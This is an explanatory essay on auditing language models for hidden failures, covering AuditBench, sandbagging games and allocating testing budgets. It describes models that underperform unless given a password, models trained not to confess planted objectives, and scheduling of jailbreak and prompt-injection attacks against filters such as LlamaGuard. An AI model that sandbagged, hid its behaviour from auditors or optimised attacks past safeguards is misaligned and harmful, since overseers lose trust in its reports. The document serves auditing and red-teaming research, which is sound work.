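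A success rate in AuditBench therefore measures how well a tool works when Claude Haiku 4.5 uses it. The ranking of tools might change with a stronger model, or with a specialist who has spent years reading autoencoder features, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Because the models are public, an auditor can give a few of them to the people or agents who will do the real audit and see which tools they use well. Testing the tools on their own would take less work, but it wouldn't show how well those people or agents can use them.

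### Games with human auditors

People have also acted as auditors. In Anthropic's 2025 hidden-objective game, three of the four teams succeeded, and the only team without the training data failed. Because the teams chose their own methods, the result is better evidence about access than about tools. A team can't repeat the game with a different tool once it has learned the answer.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, includes models with no planted failure, which AuditBench lacks. Sandbagging means that a model conceals what it can do. A red team trained five models. Two performed below their ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest. The red team could also give any model odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

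The auditors had to classify five models, two sandbagging and three honest, so calling all five honest would have scored three out of five. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, prompting and studying internals, they had classified one model correctly. They had missed one sandbagging model and classified all three honest ones as sandbagging. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, they had two out of five correct.

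| Method | On sandbagging models | On honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and prompting | Missed a model that imitated a weaker one | Odd habits looked suspicious |
| Probes for deception in the activations | Correctly pointed to one model across many tests | Raised false alarms because of the planted habits |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored full performance every time | Sometimes raised performance as well |
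| Training against refusals, or on other tests | Did not work | Did not help tell the models apart |

Training on a correct answer was the best method both for detecting that a model was hiding an ability and for recovering that ability, but it was much better at recovery than at detection. A model that improves after training on one correct answer may have been hiding the ability, or it may simply have learned from the example. An auditor who only needs to know how capable the model is can accept this ambiguity, but one who has to accuse the developer of something needs to rule out the second explanation.

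The results also depended on how much effort the red team put into planting the failures. In a trial game with simpler models, reading transcripts and prompting mostly worked, although one sandbagging model went undetected. In the final game, the red team trained its models to imitate the answers of a real weaker model, and the same methods failed. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities in pursuit of their own goals.

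AuditBench does not measure false accusations. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, the agent knows this, and it is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. A tool that raises many false suspicions could therefore score well on AuditBench but waste an auditor's time in a real audit. *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* describes a simple check for tools that compare two models. A tool given the same model twice should report no differences.

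### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Comparing two versions of a model to see what training changed is called model diffing. It changes the auditor's problem, because she can look for what is new instead of everything that might be wrong. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use a simple form of it. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. For a token v after a text x, they calculate

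Δ(v, x) = (score in the fine-tuned model) − (score in the base model).

The auditor runs both models over ordinary web text, notes the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and counts which tokens come up most often. If a model has been trained on documents about cake, the scores of cake-related words can rise even in text about something else, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the topic beforehand. On models with planted biases, the method pointed to more than a third of the biases. It requires the output scores of both models, but not access to their internals.

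*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a blog post, applies the idea to the weights and tests it on AuditBench. The change in a table of weights, ΔW, splits into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each part acts in one direction, and σ is its strength. In many AuditBench models, the first part is much stronger than the rest. The method keeps only that part and asks the resulting model 15 questions about its habits. The hope is that the first part holds the planted behaviour and the weaker parts hold the training not to confess it. The post calls this speculative, and its results are consistent with the idea but don't confirm it.

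An investigator based on GPT-5 then succeeded on 85–98% of document-trained models but only 18–38% of transcript-trained ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with the AuditBench table, because the investigator is a different model and the method also needs the base model. A plausible reason for the gap, given in the post, is that document-trained models confessed 59% of the time even before any training against confession, while transcript-trained ones confessed only 10.5% of the time. Undoing that training can't produce confessions the model wouldn't have made before it.

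Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern for this method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*. They add a second method, which exaggerates the difference between the two models' output scores during generation. It does about as well and also works without the base model if the auditor compares the target with a reference that has a safety prompt.

Gains like these can make progress on the benchmark look broader than it is. A tool that succeeds on 90% of document-trained models and 30% of transcript-trained ones would average 60% and rank first, even though it would do little or no better than chatting on the transcript-trained models. Anyone choosing between tools should ask for separate results for each of the four groups.

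Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, use planted failures to build a tool as well as to test it. They trained hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that makes these copies describe what they learned. With the add-on, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs, against 53% with the next-best tool. That comparison probably uses an older version of the benchmark, since the best tool in the current version reaches 58.0% without the add-on. The result is still impressive, because the add-on had not been trained on any AuditBench models, and it got at least some correct descriptions from 50 of the 56.

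### From planted failures to natural ones

All these results come from deliberately planted failures, but an auditor wants to find unintended ones. The most specific doubt about the comparison concerns the traces that planting leaves in a model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on one narrow subject leaves signs of that subject in its activations, even on unrelated text. Mixing in ordinary chat data weakened the signs. They concluded that narrowly finetuned models may not be realistic stand-ins for broadly trained ones.

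Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may make their models easier to audit than models whose problems emerge more diffusely. Half of the transcripts used to train their transcript-distilled models are ordinary chats, which may be one reason those models are harder to audit. Kocher and colleagues tested dilution directly by mixing in up to twice as much ordinary data as planted data. Their method beat the one used by Minder and colleagues at every ratio they tested, so some tools work better than others when the planted data is diluted. But in a real model's training, the ratio of other material is far higher than two to one.

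Diffing and similar tools are also worse at finding failures that the earlier version already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours. When the behaviour was new, the model described it in 22% and 26% of its answers, compared with 8% and 10% when the starting model already had it. The lower rates were still well above zero, which surprised the researchers. An auditor who compares this year's model with last year's should expect to miss more of the behaviours the two share than of the new ones.

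A real model may also have many bad habits, while each AuditBench model has one planted behaviour. Training for the model in Anthropic's hidden-objective game involved 52 supposed biases in the scoring system, such as a preference for whole numbers written with a decimal point. On a copy of that model, the add-on from Shenoy and colleagues drew out 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without it, but the model never said that it was trying to please its scorer. The weight-splitting method found none of the biases when it kept only the strongest part. When it kept three parts, it found three biases, and the investigator began to suspect the scoring system.

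Planting can also make a failure harder to find than a natural one. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing, where an auditor might have read it. They think real sandbagging could be easier to detect for this reason, or harder if the model adapts to attempts to expose it. The AuditBench figures could therefore overstate or understate how well a tool does in practice.

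Planting a failure can also introduce unintended behaviors. In the first version of AuditBench, a bug in the KTO data caused many models to continue past their own reply and write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts and found this behavior in 2,240, all but five of which came from KTO models. They fixed the data, retrained the models and reran every experiment. Such a bug could help or hurt a tool that works by making the model write as the user. The corrected models still have some side effects, such as occasionally making up facts about themselves. An agent that reports one of these gets no credit, even though the side effect is real.

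Designers can also only plant failures they can imagine. Suppose the 58.0% is exactly right for failures like the 14 in AuditBench, but one real failure in five is of a kind nobody has thought to plant. The tool might find all of those or none, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 66%. More runs on the same models would not narrow that range. The planting methods are similarly limited, because both teach a model by giving it text to imitate. Companies also train their models by reinforcement learning, through which a model can pick up habits that appear in no text.

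Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their groups best matches the difficulty of auditing future models. They advise people to stay uncertain and to test tools on many kinds of model. For an auditor, this probably means giving some weight to the hardest group, even though the tools look poor there. If she suspects a model has learned to conceal something, that group is arguably the closest match she has.

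A more direct test is to use natural failures that somebody has already found. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this with two open models. Their method trains a small share of the adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, and checks how much of it the model picks up compared with training all of them:

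R = (score after training a share p of the weights) / (score after training all of them).

A model that already has the behaviour should need less training to show it openly. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it never ran, but found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. The method also picked out a Gemma model that expresses distress after several turns of conversation, which two other models don't do.

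Kane and colleagues also tried the method on AuditBench models they had selected for clearly showing their planted behaviour, and it distinguished seven of them from the original model. The training examples only had to be on a topic related to that behaviour. For the model that opposes AI regulation, they used replies that dismissed a company's internal safety checks. The auditor therefore needs at least a rough suspicion of the behaviour, but doesn't have to know its trigger. She also needs permission to train the model.

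Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. Their natural examples are also biased, like any track record, because they include only failures that someone found. A tool that does well on them may be good at finding natural failures in general, or only at finding those that were not very well hidden.

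## Dividing a testing budget among several methods

The auditor in the first section had the budget to use only one method properly. With a larger budget, she can combine several, and each method's value then depends on what it finds that the others would miss. Each method's average benchmark score doesn't measure this.

### Three units of budget

In the first section's invented table, A, B and C each find a failure of their matching structure with probability 0.7 per unit of budget, and any other failure with probability 0.1. Suppose the auditor has three units and each try is independent. If she spends all three on A, the probability that every try misses a failure of structure 1 is 0.3³ = 0.027, so she finds it with probability 0.973. For structures 2 and 3, the probability is only 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

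If she spends one unit on each of the three methods, one has a 0.7 chance of finding the failure and the other two have a 0.1 chance each, whatever the failure's structure. All three miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243, so she finds it with probability 0.757. The table also includes method D, which finds a failure of any structure with probability 0.35.

| How she spends three units | Structure 1 | Structure 2 | Structure 3 | Average |
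|---|---|---|---|---|
| A three times | 0.973 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.505 |
| A twice, B once | 0.919 | 0.757 | 0.271 | 0.649 |
| A, B and C once each | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| D three times | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 |

Each repeat of A adds less than the one before. The first try finds a structure 1 failure with probability 0.7, and the next two add 0.21 and 0.063. D was the best choice for an auditor who had one unit of budget and knew nothing about the structure, but with three units the mixture of specialists does better. The best single method therefore may not be part of the best set.

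An even split can still be best when she thinks one structure is considerably more likely than the others. Suppose she has only methods A, B and C, and considers structures 2 and 3 equally likely. She should still use each method once unless she gives structure 1 a probability above 0.6. Between 0.6 and about 0.82, she should use A twice and one of the others once. Above that, she should use A all three times.

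A mixture of methods is itself a search method, so the no-free-lunch theorems apply to it too. Averaged over all possible functions, it ties with each of its parts, provided that the parts don't repeat one another's prompts. Dividing the budget among A, B and C does better here, even though they tied when the auditor could use only one, because the table assumes that every failure has one of three structures and that some method matches each of them. An auditor who makes that assumption already believes a good deal about where failures are.

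### Shared blind spots

Suppose the three methods are search tools from different companies that aim at the same list of behaviours. Each tool finds structure 1 with probability 0.7 and each of the other two structures with probability 0.1. Using each tool once then finds structure 1 with probability 0.973 and each of the others with probability 0.271. Using one tool three times gives the same probabilities, so splitting the budget gains nothing, even though the tools come from different companies.

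Overlap reduces coverage less if each structure still has a method that is especially good at finding its failures. In the worst case, A already finds every structure 1 failure that B and C find. Using each method once then gives 0.7 for every structure instead of 0.757, still well above the 0.505 average for A alone.

It is also optimistic to assume that repeated tries are independent. A might always find 70% of structure 1 failures and never find the other 30%, for instance because they occur in a language it doesn't use. Three tries would then find no more than one try would, and the average for spending everything on A would fall from 0.505 to as little as 0.3. Software engineers face the same problem when they combine ways of finding bugs. In *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) showed that the result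 depends on a subtle interaction between how effective each technique is and how much the techniques depend on one another.

If we add a fourth structure that no method finds and give it probability r, the average for using each method once becomes 0.757(1 − r), and the average for using A three times becomes 0.505(1 − r). At r = 0.25 these are about 0.57 and 0.38, and at r = 0.9 they are about 0.08 and 0.05. If the failure has the fourth structure, splitting the budget doesn't help. The most attractive feature of the even split was a good chance against every failure in the table, but the auditor's worst-case chance is now zero however she divides the money.

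Before dividing the budget, an auditor can look for shared blind spots by checking whether her methods use the same judge, seed scenarios, attacking model or level of access. Methods that rely on the same judge will all miss any harm it fails to recognise, so a second judge may be more useful than a fourth search tool.

### Running methods in turn

If the auditor has no estimates of how likely each method is to find the failure, but believes that at least one of her k methods would eventually find it, she can give each method one query in rotation. If the best method alone would find the failure on its nth query, she needs at most k × n queries, because no method will have had more than n turns by then. With three methods, she needs at most 3,000 queries to find a failure that the best method alone would find in 1,000.

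No other plan has a better guarantee. In *Optimal Constructions of Hybrid Algorithms*, Kao, Ma and colleagues describe the problem as robots exploring paths, only one of which leads to the goal. With one robot for each of w paths, even the best plan can require the robots to walk a total of w times the direct distance to the goal, and choosing paths at random doesn't improve this worst case.

The auditor can protect herself against an overrated search tool by alternating it with a random order through the same prompts. She then needs at most about twice as many queries as the random order alone, which is worthwhile if the tool might be many times faster. The guarantee is much weaker when she alternates among 30 methods, because she might need 30 times as many queries as the best one alone.

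The guarantee also depends on her spending the same amount on each method as she alternates between them. If a long conversation costs a dollar and a prompt costs a cent, she should run a hundred prompts for each conversation. If she divides a fixed total of 9,000 queries equally among three methods, she finds any failure that at least one method would find within 3,000 queries, but she may miss a failure that the best method needs 4,000 to find.

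Each method must also continue from where it stopped. A search program can save its state, but a team of human testers who leave for other work may have to start again. Kao and colleagues' version of this problem has fewer robots than paths, so a robot has to walk back before it tries another path. With three paths and one robot, the best fixed plan makes each trip half as long again as the one before, and can cost up to

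1 + 2 × 3³/2² = 14.5

times the direct walk. The 2 in the formula pays for the walk back. A tester who restarts a method without that expense would pay at most about 7.75 times as much, which is still far more than three. Auditors should therefore avoid switching away from a method that is expensive to restart.

A schedule based on past results can do better than giving each method equal turns. *Combining Multiple Heuristics Online* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) gives ways to compute a schedule that reduces the average time to solve a problem, using only how long each method took on earlier problems. They assume every method can solve every problem given enough time, which is optimistic for an audit. Streeter and Golovin's algorithm in *An Online Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions* learns a schedule while working through a series of jobs, and they tested it on programs that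 solve logic problems. An auditor could treat each model with a planted failure as a job, but the schedule would then depend on which failures the benchmark includes.

### Choosing a set that covers known failures

Suppose the auditor has a list of 12 known failures and has recorded which methods find each one. One search tool finds failures 1 to 8, another finds 1 to 7, and a white-box tool finds 9 to 11. If she has the budget for two methods and picks the two with the highest scores, she gets both search tools and covers 8 failures. If she instead picks the highest-scoring tool and then the one that finds the most failures the first tool missed, she covers 11.

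Computer scientists call this second procedure greedy selection, and it doesn't always find the best set. Suppose that, out of eight failures, one tool finds 1 to 4, another finds 5 to 8, and a third finds 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. Greedy selection picks the third tool first, then the second, and finds seven failures. The first two tools together find all eight.

There is a limit to how badly greedy selection can do. Let M be the largest number of failures that any k methods can cover together. At each step, the k methods in that best set could between them close the whole gap between M and the current total. At least one of them must therefore close 1/k of the gap, and greedy selection picks a method that adds at least as much. The gap shrinks by a factor of at most (1 − 1/k) at every step, so after k steps the coverage is at least

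[1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] × M.

The guarantee is 75% of M for two methods and about 70% for three. As k grows, it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, but never below. It is relative to the best set of the same size drawn from the same methods. If no available method finds failure 12, no set can cover it, and the guarantee doesn't apply to failures missing from the list.

The auditor can also choose each method after seeing what the previous ones found. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) proves that greedy selection then keeps the same guarantee under a condition called adaptive submodularity, which roughly means that the expected benefit of a method never rises as more results come in. When methods differ in price, the auditor should choose the one with the highest expected benefit per dollar.

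Audits can easily break this condition. A white-box tool might suggest that a model has an odd interest in one country. A conversation about that country then becomes the most promising next step, though the auditor had no reason to try it before. Greedy selection undervalues the tool because it ignores what the clue makes possible later. AuditBench describes a real example, in which a tool that wrote users' messages led the agent to ask about their employers. An auditor who expects such clues should plan methods in pairs, for example by treating "read the internals, then chat about whatever turns up" as one method with a single budget.

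### Letting results move the budget

An auditor who tests hundreds of requests can shift her budget towards the methods that have worked so far. This is a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must decide whether to keep playing a good one or try another.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) applies the idea to a fixed library of 30 attack methods. For each harmful request, the scheduler chooses which methods to try and in what order, and stops at the first success or after five attempts. The researchers first measured each method's success rate on 50 requests, then tested the scheduler on a separate benchmark. They targeted DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2, and tested GPT-5.2 again behind each of three defences. Backtranslation tries to reconstruct the request behind a reply, SmoothLLM checks how the model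 responds to slightly altered copies of the prompt, and LlamaGuard is a separate model that classifies inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe.

The simplest scheduler sorts the methods by past success rate. A more elaborate one gives those rates to GPT-4o, an older language model, together with descriptions of the methods, the target and the request, and asks it for a ranking. Thompson sampling starts from the past rates and then learns from results. For each method it keeps two numbers, which start at

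α = 5p + 1 and β = 5(1 − p) + 1,

where p is the past success rate. These define a Beta distribution, a spread of plausible success rates with mean α/(α + β), which narrows as the two numbers grow. Before each request, the scheduler draws one random value from every method's distribution and tries the methods from the highest draw to the lowest. Afterwards it adds 1 to α for a method that succeeded and 1 to β for one that failed. Methods that it didn't try stay the same.

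A method that worked 60% of the time in the past starts with α = 4 and β = 3, a mean of 4/7, or 0.57. If it fails on the first request, β becomes 4 and the mean drops to 0.50. If it succeeds, α becomes 5 and the mean rises to 0.625. A second method with a past rate of 40% starts at 3/7, or 0.43. If the first method fails three times in a row from the start, its mean falls to 0.40, and the second method then usually goes first. The past record comes from 50 requests but counts for only as much as five new ones, so the scheduler quickly stops prioritising a method that no longer works well.

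A fourth scheduler combines the language model's ranking with feedback. The table gives the success rates on GPT-5.2 for one attempt and then for up to five.

| What sets the order | No added defence | Backtranslation | SmoothLLM | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past rates | 36%, 77% | 12%, 62% | 27%, 51% | 3%, 19% |
| Past rates and a language model's guidance | 39%, 79% | 31%, 67% | 27%, 54% | 5%, 28% |
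| Past rates and feedback (Thompson sampling) | 43.2%, 77.6% | 25.4%, 62.2% | 26.2%, 54.8% | 5.4%, 25.4% |
| All three | 44%, 79.8% | 39%, 67% | 27.6%, 55% | 14%, 34.6% |

Without a defence, the choice of scheduler hardly matters to a tester who can make five attempts. With LlamaGuard in place, the method that ranked first drops out of the top ten, and the one that ranked seventh becomes the best. If the tester keeps the old order, success within five attempts falls to 19%, but combining past success rates with guidance and feedback recovers some of the loss.

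Part of that fall would occur in any order, because LlamaGuard blocks some replies whichever method produced them. The schedulers therefore need to be compared within each column. With LlamaGuard, a better order raises success within five attempts from 19% to 34.6%. With SmoothLLM, the best scheduler gains only four points over using past rates.

When the old ranking is good, experimenting lowers the first-attempt success rate. Sorting by past success rates succeeded on the first attempt 92% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, against 86.2% for Thompson sampling, and 59% against 49.8% on Gemma-4-26B. An auditor testing a slightly updated model behind the same defences can probably keep last year's order. If the defences have changed, she should update the order as new results come in.

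The researchers also removed the past rates, which a new library of methods would not have. These are the results on GPT-5.2 without an added defence, again for one attempt and then for up to five.

| What sets the order | With past rates | Without past rates |
|---|---|---|
| Past rates, or random order without them | 36%, 77% | 5%, 19% |
| A language model's guidance | 39%, 79% | 20%, 55% |
| Feedback (Thompson sampling) | 43.2%, 77.6% | 40%, 64% |
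| Guidance and feedback | 44%, 79.8% | 32%, 61% |

Thompson sampling does only slightly worse on the first attempt, because over many requests it learns which methods work. Adding the language model's guidance to feedback makes the results worse here. This may be due to the scoring rule, which gives the language model's top choice 30 points, the next 29, and so on, then adds the logarithm of (1 + successes)/(1 + failures). A method with nine failures and no successes loses about 2.3 points, so it drops only about two places. If the language model ranks a useless method near the top, feedback takes a long time to move it down.

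Guidance also uses more tokens than Thompson sampling, which needs no language model calls to rank the methods. On GPT-5.2 without a defence, ranking the methods took about 11,900 tokens per request, while running the attacks took about 3,400. Most of the 11,900 were cached, which usually makes them cheaper. However, Thompson sampling's success rate within five attempts varied by two to eight percentage points with the order of the requests, while the rate for the scheduler that combined guidance with feedback varied by at most two. An auditor works through her requests in only one order, so a difference of a point or two between schedulers should not influence her choice.

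All of this applies to an auditor who knows the kind of failure and wants a way to elicit it. The requests are already known to be harmful, and the success rates have the weaknesses that Chouldechova and colleagues describe. Feedback helps only with later requests, because the scheduler fixes the order of attempts for each request in advance and can't change the next attempt when one fails. The protocol would therefore help very little in a search for one failure on one request.

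*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) uses a bandit to choose among ten prompt styles, each with its own trained generator. One version favours styles that have worked but adds a bonus for styles it has rarely tried. On GPT-4o, this version succeeded 29.8% of the time with one attempt, compared with 48.2% for a rival method. With ten attempts, it succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the rival. Ziakas and colleagues acknowledge that a bandit may not settle on the best style when the query budget is small. They also suggest using a bandit to choose among whole red-teaming methods, including human testers.

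They present the bandit's choices as a diagnosis of each model's weaknesses, which needs some caution because two versions of the bandit favoured different styles on the same model. On GPT-4o, the version with the bonus used historical scenarios most, in 23.7% of its attempts, while another version, which mostly repeated whichever style had worked best so far, used slang in 45.8%. The style a bandit uses most may reflect a few lucky early results, so an auditor who wants to know which style works best should give every style the same number of tries.

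### Before the first success

Bandit algorithms learn mainly from differences in how often each method finds failures, and when failures are rare there may be no finds to compare. Suppose one method finds a failure once in 1,000 tries on average and another once in 10,000, and the auditor gives each 200 tries. The first finds nothing with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82, and the second with probability about 0.98. About 80% of the time, both find nothing and the auditor has no reason to prefer either, even though the first finds failures ten times as often on average.

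Thompson sampling without past rates then behaves much like running the methods in turn. Each miss makes a method slightly less likely to be picked next, so the untried ones become more likely. This is a sensible way to search, but the auditor could do it without a bandit algorithm. The more serious problem is that by the time she gets the information she needs, she has already found the failure she was looking for.

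Past success rates influence the order in which methods are tried before the first success, and they can mislead. With the starting values from the scheduling study, a method that worked 60% of the time must miss 21 times in a row before its mean falls to that of an untried method with a past rate of zero. That seems reasonable if the new failure resembles the old ones, but otherwise the scheduler uses its early budget on methods that suited a different problem. The simplest scheduler succeeded on 19% of requests even in the study's hardest condition, so the results don't show how these schedulers perform when nearly everything fails.

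The same problem affects systems that build up their own collection of methods. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads research papers, writes new attacks and records their success rates and costs, which another part of the system uses to choose among them. If a new attack succeeds on less than 30% of a validation set, the system reworks it before adding it. This check helps catch faulty code, but it also favours methods that often succeed on familiar requests. A tool that finds one serious failure in every thousand tries would have trouble meeting that threshold.

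A judge that grades replies on a scale, not just pass or fail, can give the auditor some information before any method finds a failure. If one method's replies score three out of ten and another's score zero, the auditor has a reason to continue with the first. This works only if scores rise as the search gets closer to a failure, and they may not when the trigger is an exact password.

### Rewarding coverage

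A search that rewards coverage can move on to an untried category even when nothing has succeeded. Once some tests do succeed, rewarding coverage also keeps the search from concentrating on one weakness. A bandit that rewards every success will give nearly all the budget to a method that keeps succeeding through the same weakness, even if another method succeeds rarely but finds a new weakness each time. If the bandit rewards only the first success in each category, the repetitive method gets no further reward after its first success, and the problem becomes the coverage problem that greedy selection handles well.

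Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, measured this trade-off for prompt injections hidden in material an AI agent reads. They used a published taxonomy of 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. One strategy refined a single starting attack known to be strong. The second tried every sub-technique, then reworked the failed attempts using a judge's diagnosis of what went wrong. Both had up to 529 attempts per scenario against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. Refining the strong attack succeeded in 67.0% of scenarios, using 20 of the 34 techniques. The second strategy succeeded in only 42.9%, but used 31.

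The refinement strategy is the better choice for measuring how often an attacker with a good starting point would succeed. The sweep is probably better for a developer who wants to find and fix weaknesses, despite its lower score. Together, the two strategies succeeded in 70.6% of scenarios and used 32 techniques. Adding the sweep to refinement raised the success rate only slightly but contributed 12 more techniques.

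Other systems show the same pattern. Damianakis and Psounis cite ASPIRE, a red-teaming system in which a search that only exploited known successes had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81. They also report that OpenAI's GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender.

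They state the reason for caring about coverage as an inequality. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which the model withstands the best attempts that use technique class c, let C be all the classes, and let S be the classes that the test included. Then

lowest R(c) in S ≥ lowest R(c) in C.

A test that leaves out the class of attack a model is weakest against makes the model look more robust than it is. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker was free to use that technique too, but evidently didn't use it enough.

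AUTOPI's coverage scores have a circularity problem, because it builds its attacks from the same taxonomy used to measure their variety. To check for this, Damianakis and Psounis labelled every method's successful attacks with the same procedure, ignoring which technique the attacker had intended. They also compared the methods on equal numbers of successes, since a method with more successes has more chances to cover a technique. With 98 successes each, AUTOPI covered 22.9 techniques on average and the best rival 20.4, a much smaller lead than 31 against 22 in the full results. They also used two measures of variety in the attacks' wording that didn't depend on the taxonomy. The rival matched AUTOPI on one and beat it on the other, though AUTOPI led on both for the scenarios that its starting attack couldn't break. AUTOPI's advantage in variety seems real, but smaller than the full results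 suggest.

Each attacker succeeded in only four to six of the 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust target. AUTOPI covered five of the six classes and the other attackers covered between one and four, but with so few successes, a single scenario can change the ranking.

The people who write a method's categories decide what counts as a new discovery. AUTOPI's taxonomy classifies ways of constructing an attack, while the harmful goals come from the benchmark, so a tester could cover all 34 techniques without looking for any harm that the benchmark's designers left out. Rainbow Teaming, an earlier method, tries to fill a grid of attack styles and kinds of risk, both of which people defined by hand. Zhou and colleagues tested a much longer list of harms, with 314 risk categories from a published taxonomy, but people also defined those categories.

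The order in which techniques are tried also reflects the auditor's judgement. Damianakis and Psounis put the techniques they thought most likely to work near the front of the sweep and stopped each scenario at its first success. Of the 132 sub-techniques, 54 produced no success, but some of these may have come too late in the order to get a fair test. An auditor who wants to know which categories work, not only whether any does, should continue the search after the first success or change the order between scenarios.

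An auditor who doesn't know what kind of failure to look for needs categories of behaviour more than categories of technique. She could combine the developer's list of risks with user complaints and reports of failures in other companies' models, since different people wrote them for different purposes. A secret loyalty to one country might still fit none of these categories, so she can reserve part of the budget for testers who never see them and can report anything they find odd.

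## What a clean result supports and when to stop

Suppose the auditor has spent her budget and found nothing. The developer asks how likely the model is to still have a harmful behaviour, and whether another week of testing would be worth the money. To answer either question, the auditor needs to know how likely her tests were to find a failure if there was one.

### Updating on a failed search

Let π be the probability of a failure before testing, and let d be the detection probability of all her tests together. If the model has the failure, she gets a clean result with probability 1 − d. If it doesn't, she always gets one, assuming that she checks every suspicious reply and throws out the false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a failure after a clean result is

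π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)].

Suppose she started with a probability of 20%. In the previous section's invented example, d was 0.757 if she gave methods A, B and C one unit of budget each, and the formula gives 0.0486 / 0.8486, or 5.7%. If she used one method three times on a failure it suits badly, d was 0.271 and the probability falls only to 15.4%. If none of her methods could find the failure, d was zero and the probability stays at 20%.

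Her report could list the same number of prompts, hours and dollars in all three cases. She doesn't know d, because it depends on the failure structure, and planted failures let her estimate it only for similar failures. To get from 20% to 1%, she would need a d of about 0.96. The best tool in AuditBench reached 86.6% on the group of models that suited it best, which would leave 3.2%.

She can at least include her doubts about d in the calculation. Suppose she thinks that, if there is a failure, there is a 50% chance that her three methods can't find it and a 50% chance that they have a 0.757 probability of finding it. A clean result then lowers the probability of a failure from 20% to 13.4%. If she runs the same methods again and finds nothing, it falls to 11.7%, and no number of repeats can bring it below 11.1%. After the first clean round, if a failure exists, there is already an 80% chance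 that these methods can't find it.

### Three estimates that don't need a detection probability

Some statistical tools do without d, but they rely instead on assumptions about how the tester chose the tests.

The simplest way to interpret a clean result is to calculate an upper limit on the model's failure rate. If the model fails in a share p of its uses, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that chance is about 5%, and it would be even lower if the failure rate were higher. After 3,000 clean tests, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For other values of n, the 95% limit is roughly 3/n.

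A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 failures in ten million uses. To lower the limit to one expected failure in ten million uses, she would need about 30 million clean tests. The tests must also be random draws from the uses she cares about, and the judge must recognise failures. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%. If the 3,000 prompts are 30 ideas with 100 near-identical variations each, she has closer to 30 tests, and the limit is about 10%.

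A second tool uses the failures that the auditor did find. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme treats software testing as a search for new species, like an ecologist's survey of a forest. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses this idea to estimate the discovery probability, which is the chance that the next test shows a kind of behaviour that no earlier test has shown. The Good–Turing estimate of it is

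(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of tests).

If 12 kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 1,000 tests, the next test has about a 1.2% chance of showing a new kind. This estimate comes from imagining the 1,000 tests in random order, with each test showing at most one kind of failure. The last test shows a new kind only if no other test shows that kind, which is true of 12 of the 1,000 tests.

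The remaining 1.2% might consist of a dozen kinds that each turn up once in a thousand tests, or of 12,000 kinds that each turn up once in a million. The estimate doesn't distinguish between these two cases or account for how harmful each kind is.

If an auditor has found no failures, she has seen no kind of failure exactly once, so the formula puts the chance of a new kind at zero, which is far too reassuring. She can count kinds of harmless behaviour as well. A first failure would be a new kind of behaviour, so its chance can't be higher than the chance of any new kind, and the estimate becomes an upper bound. After 1,000 clean tests, however, the 3/n rule already gives a limit of 0.3%. Counting harmless kinds improves on that only if almost every kind has appeared more than once.

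The estimate is probably more useful for deciding which method to continue. In the earlier invented comparison, the tool's 5,000 harmful replies came from only three weaknesses, so its discovery probability is close to zero. If six of the eight weaknesses the human team found appeared only once in its 300 conversations, the team's discovery probability is about 2% per conversation. The team is then probably the better source of new findings, even though each conversation costs as much as about 333 prompts.

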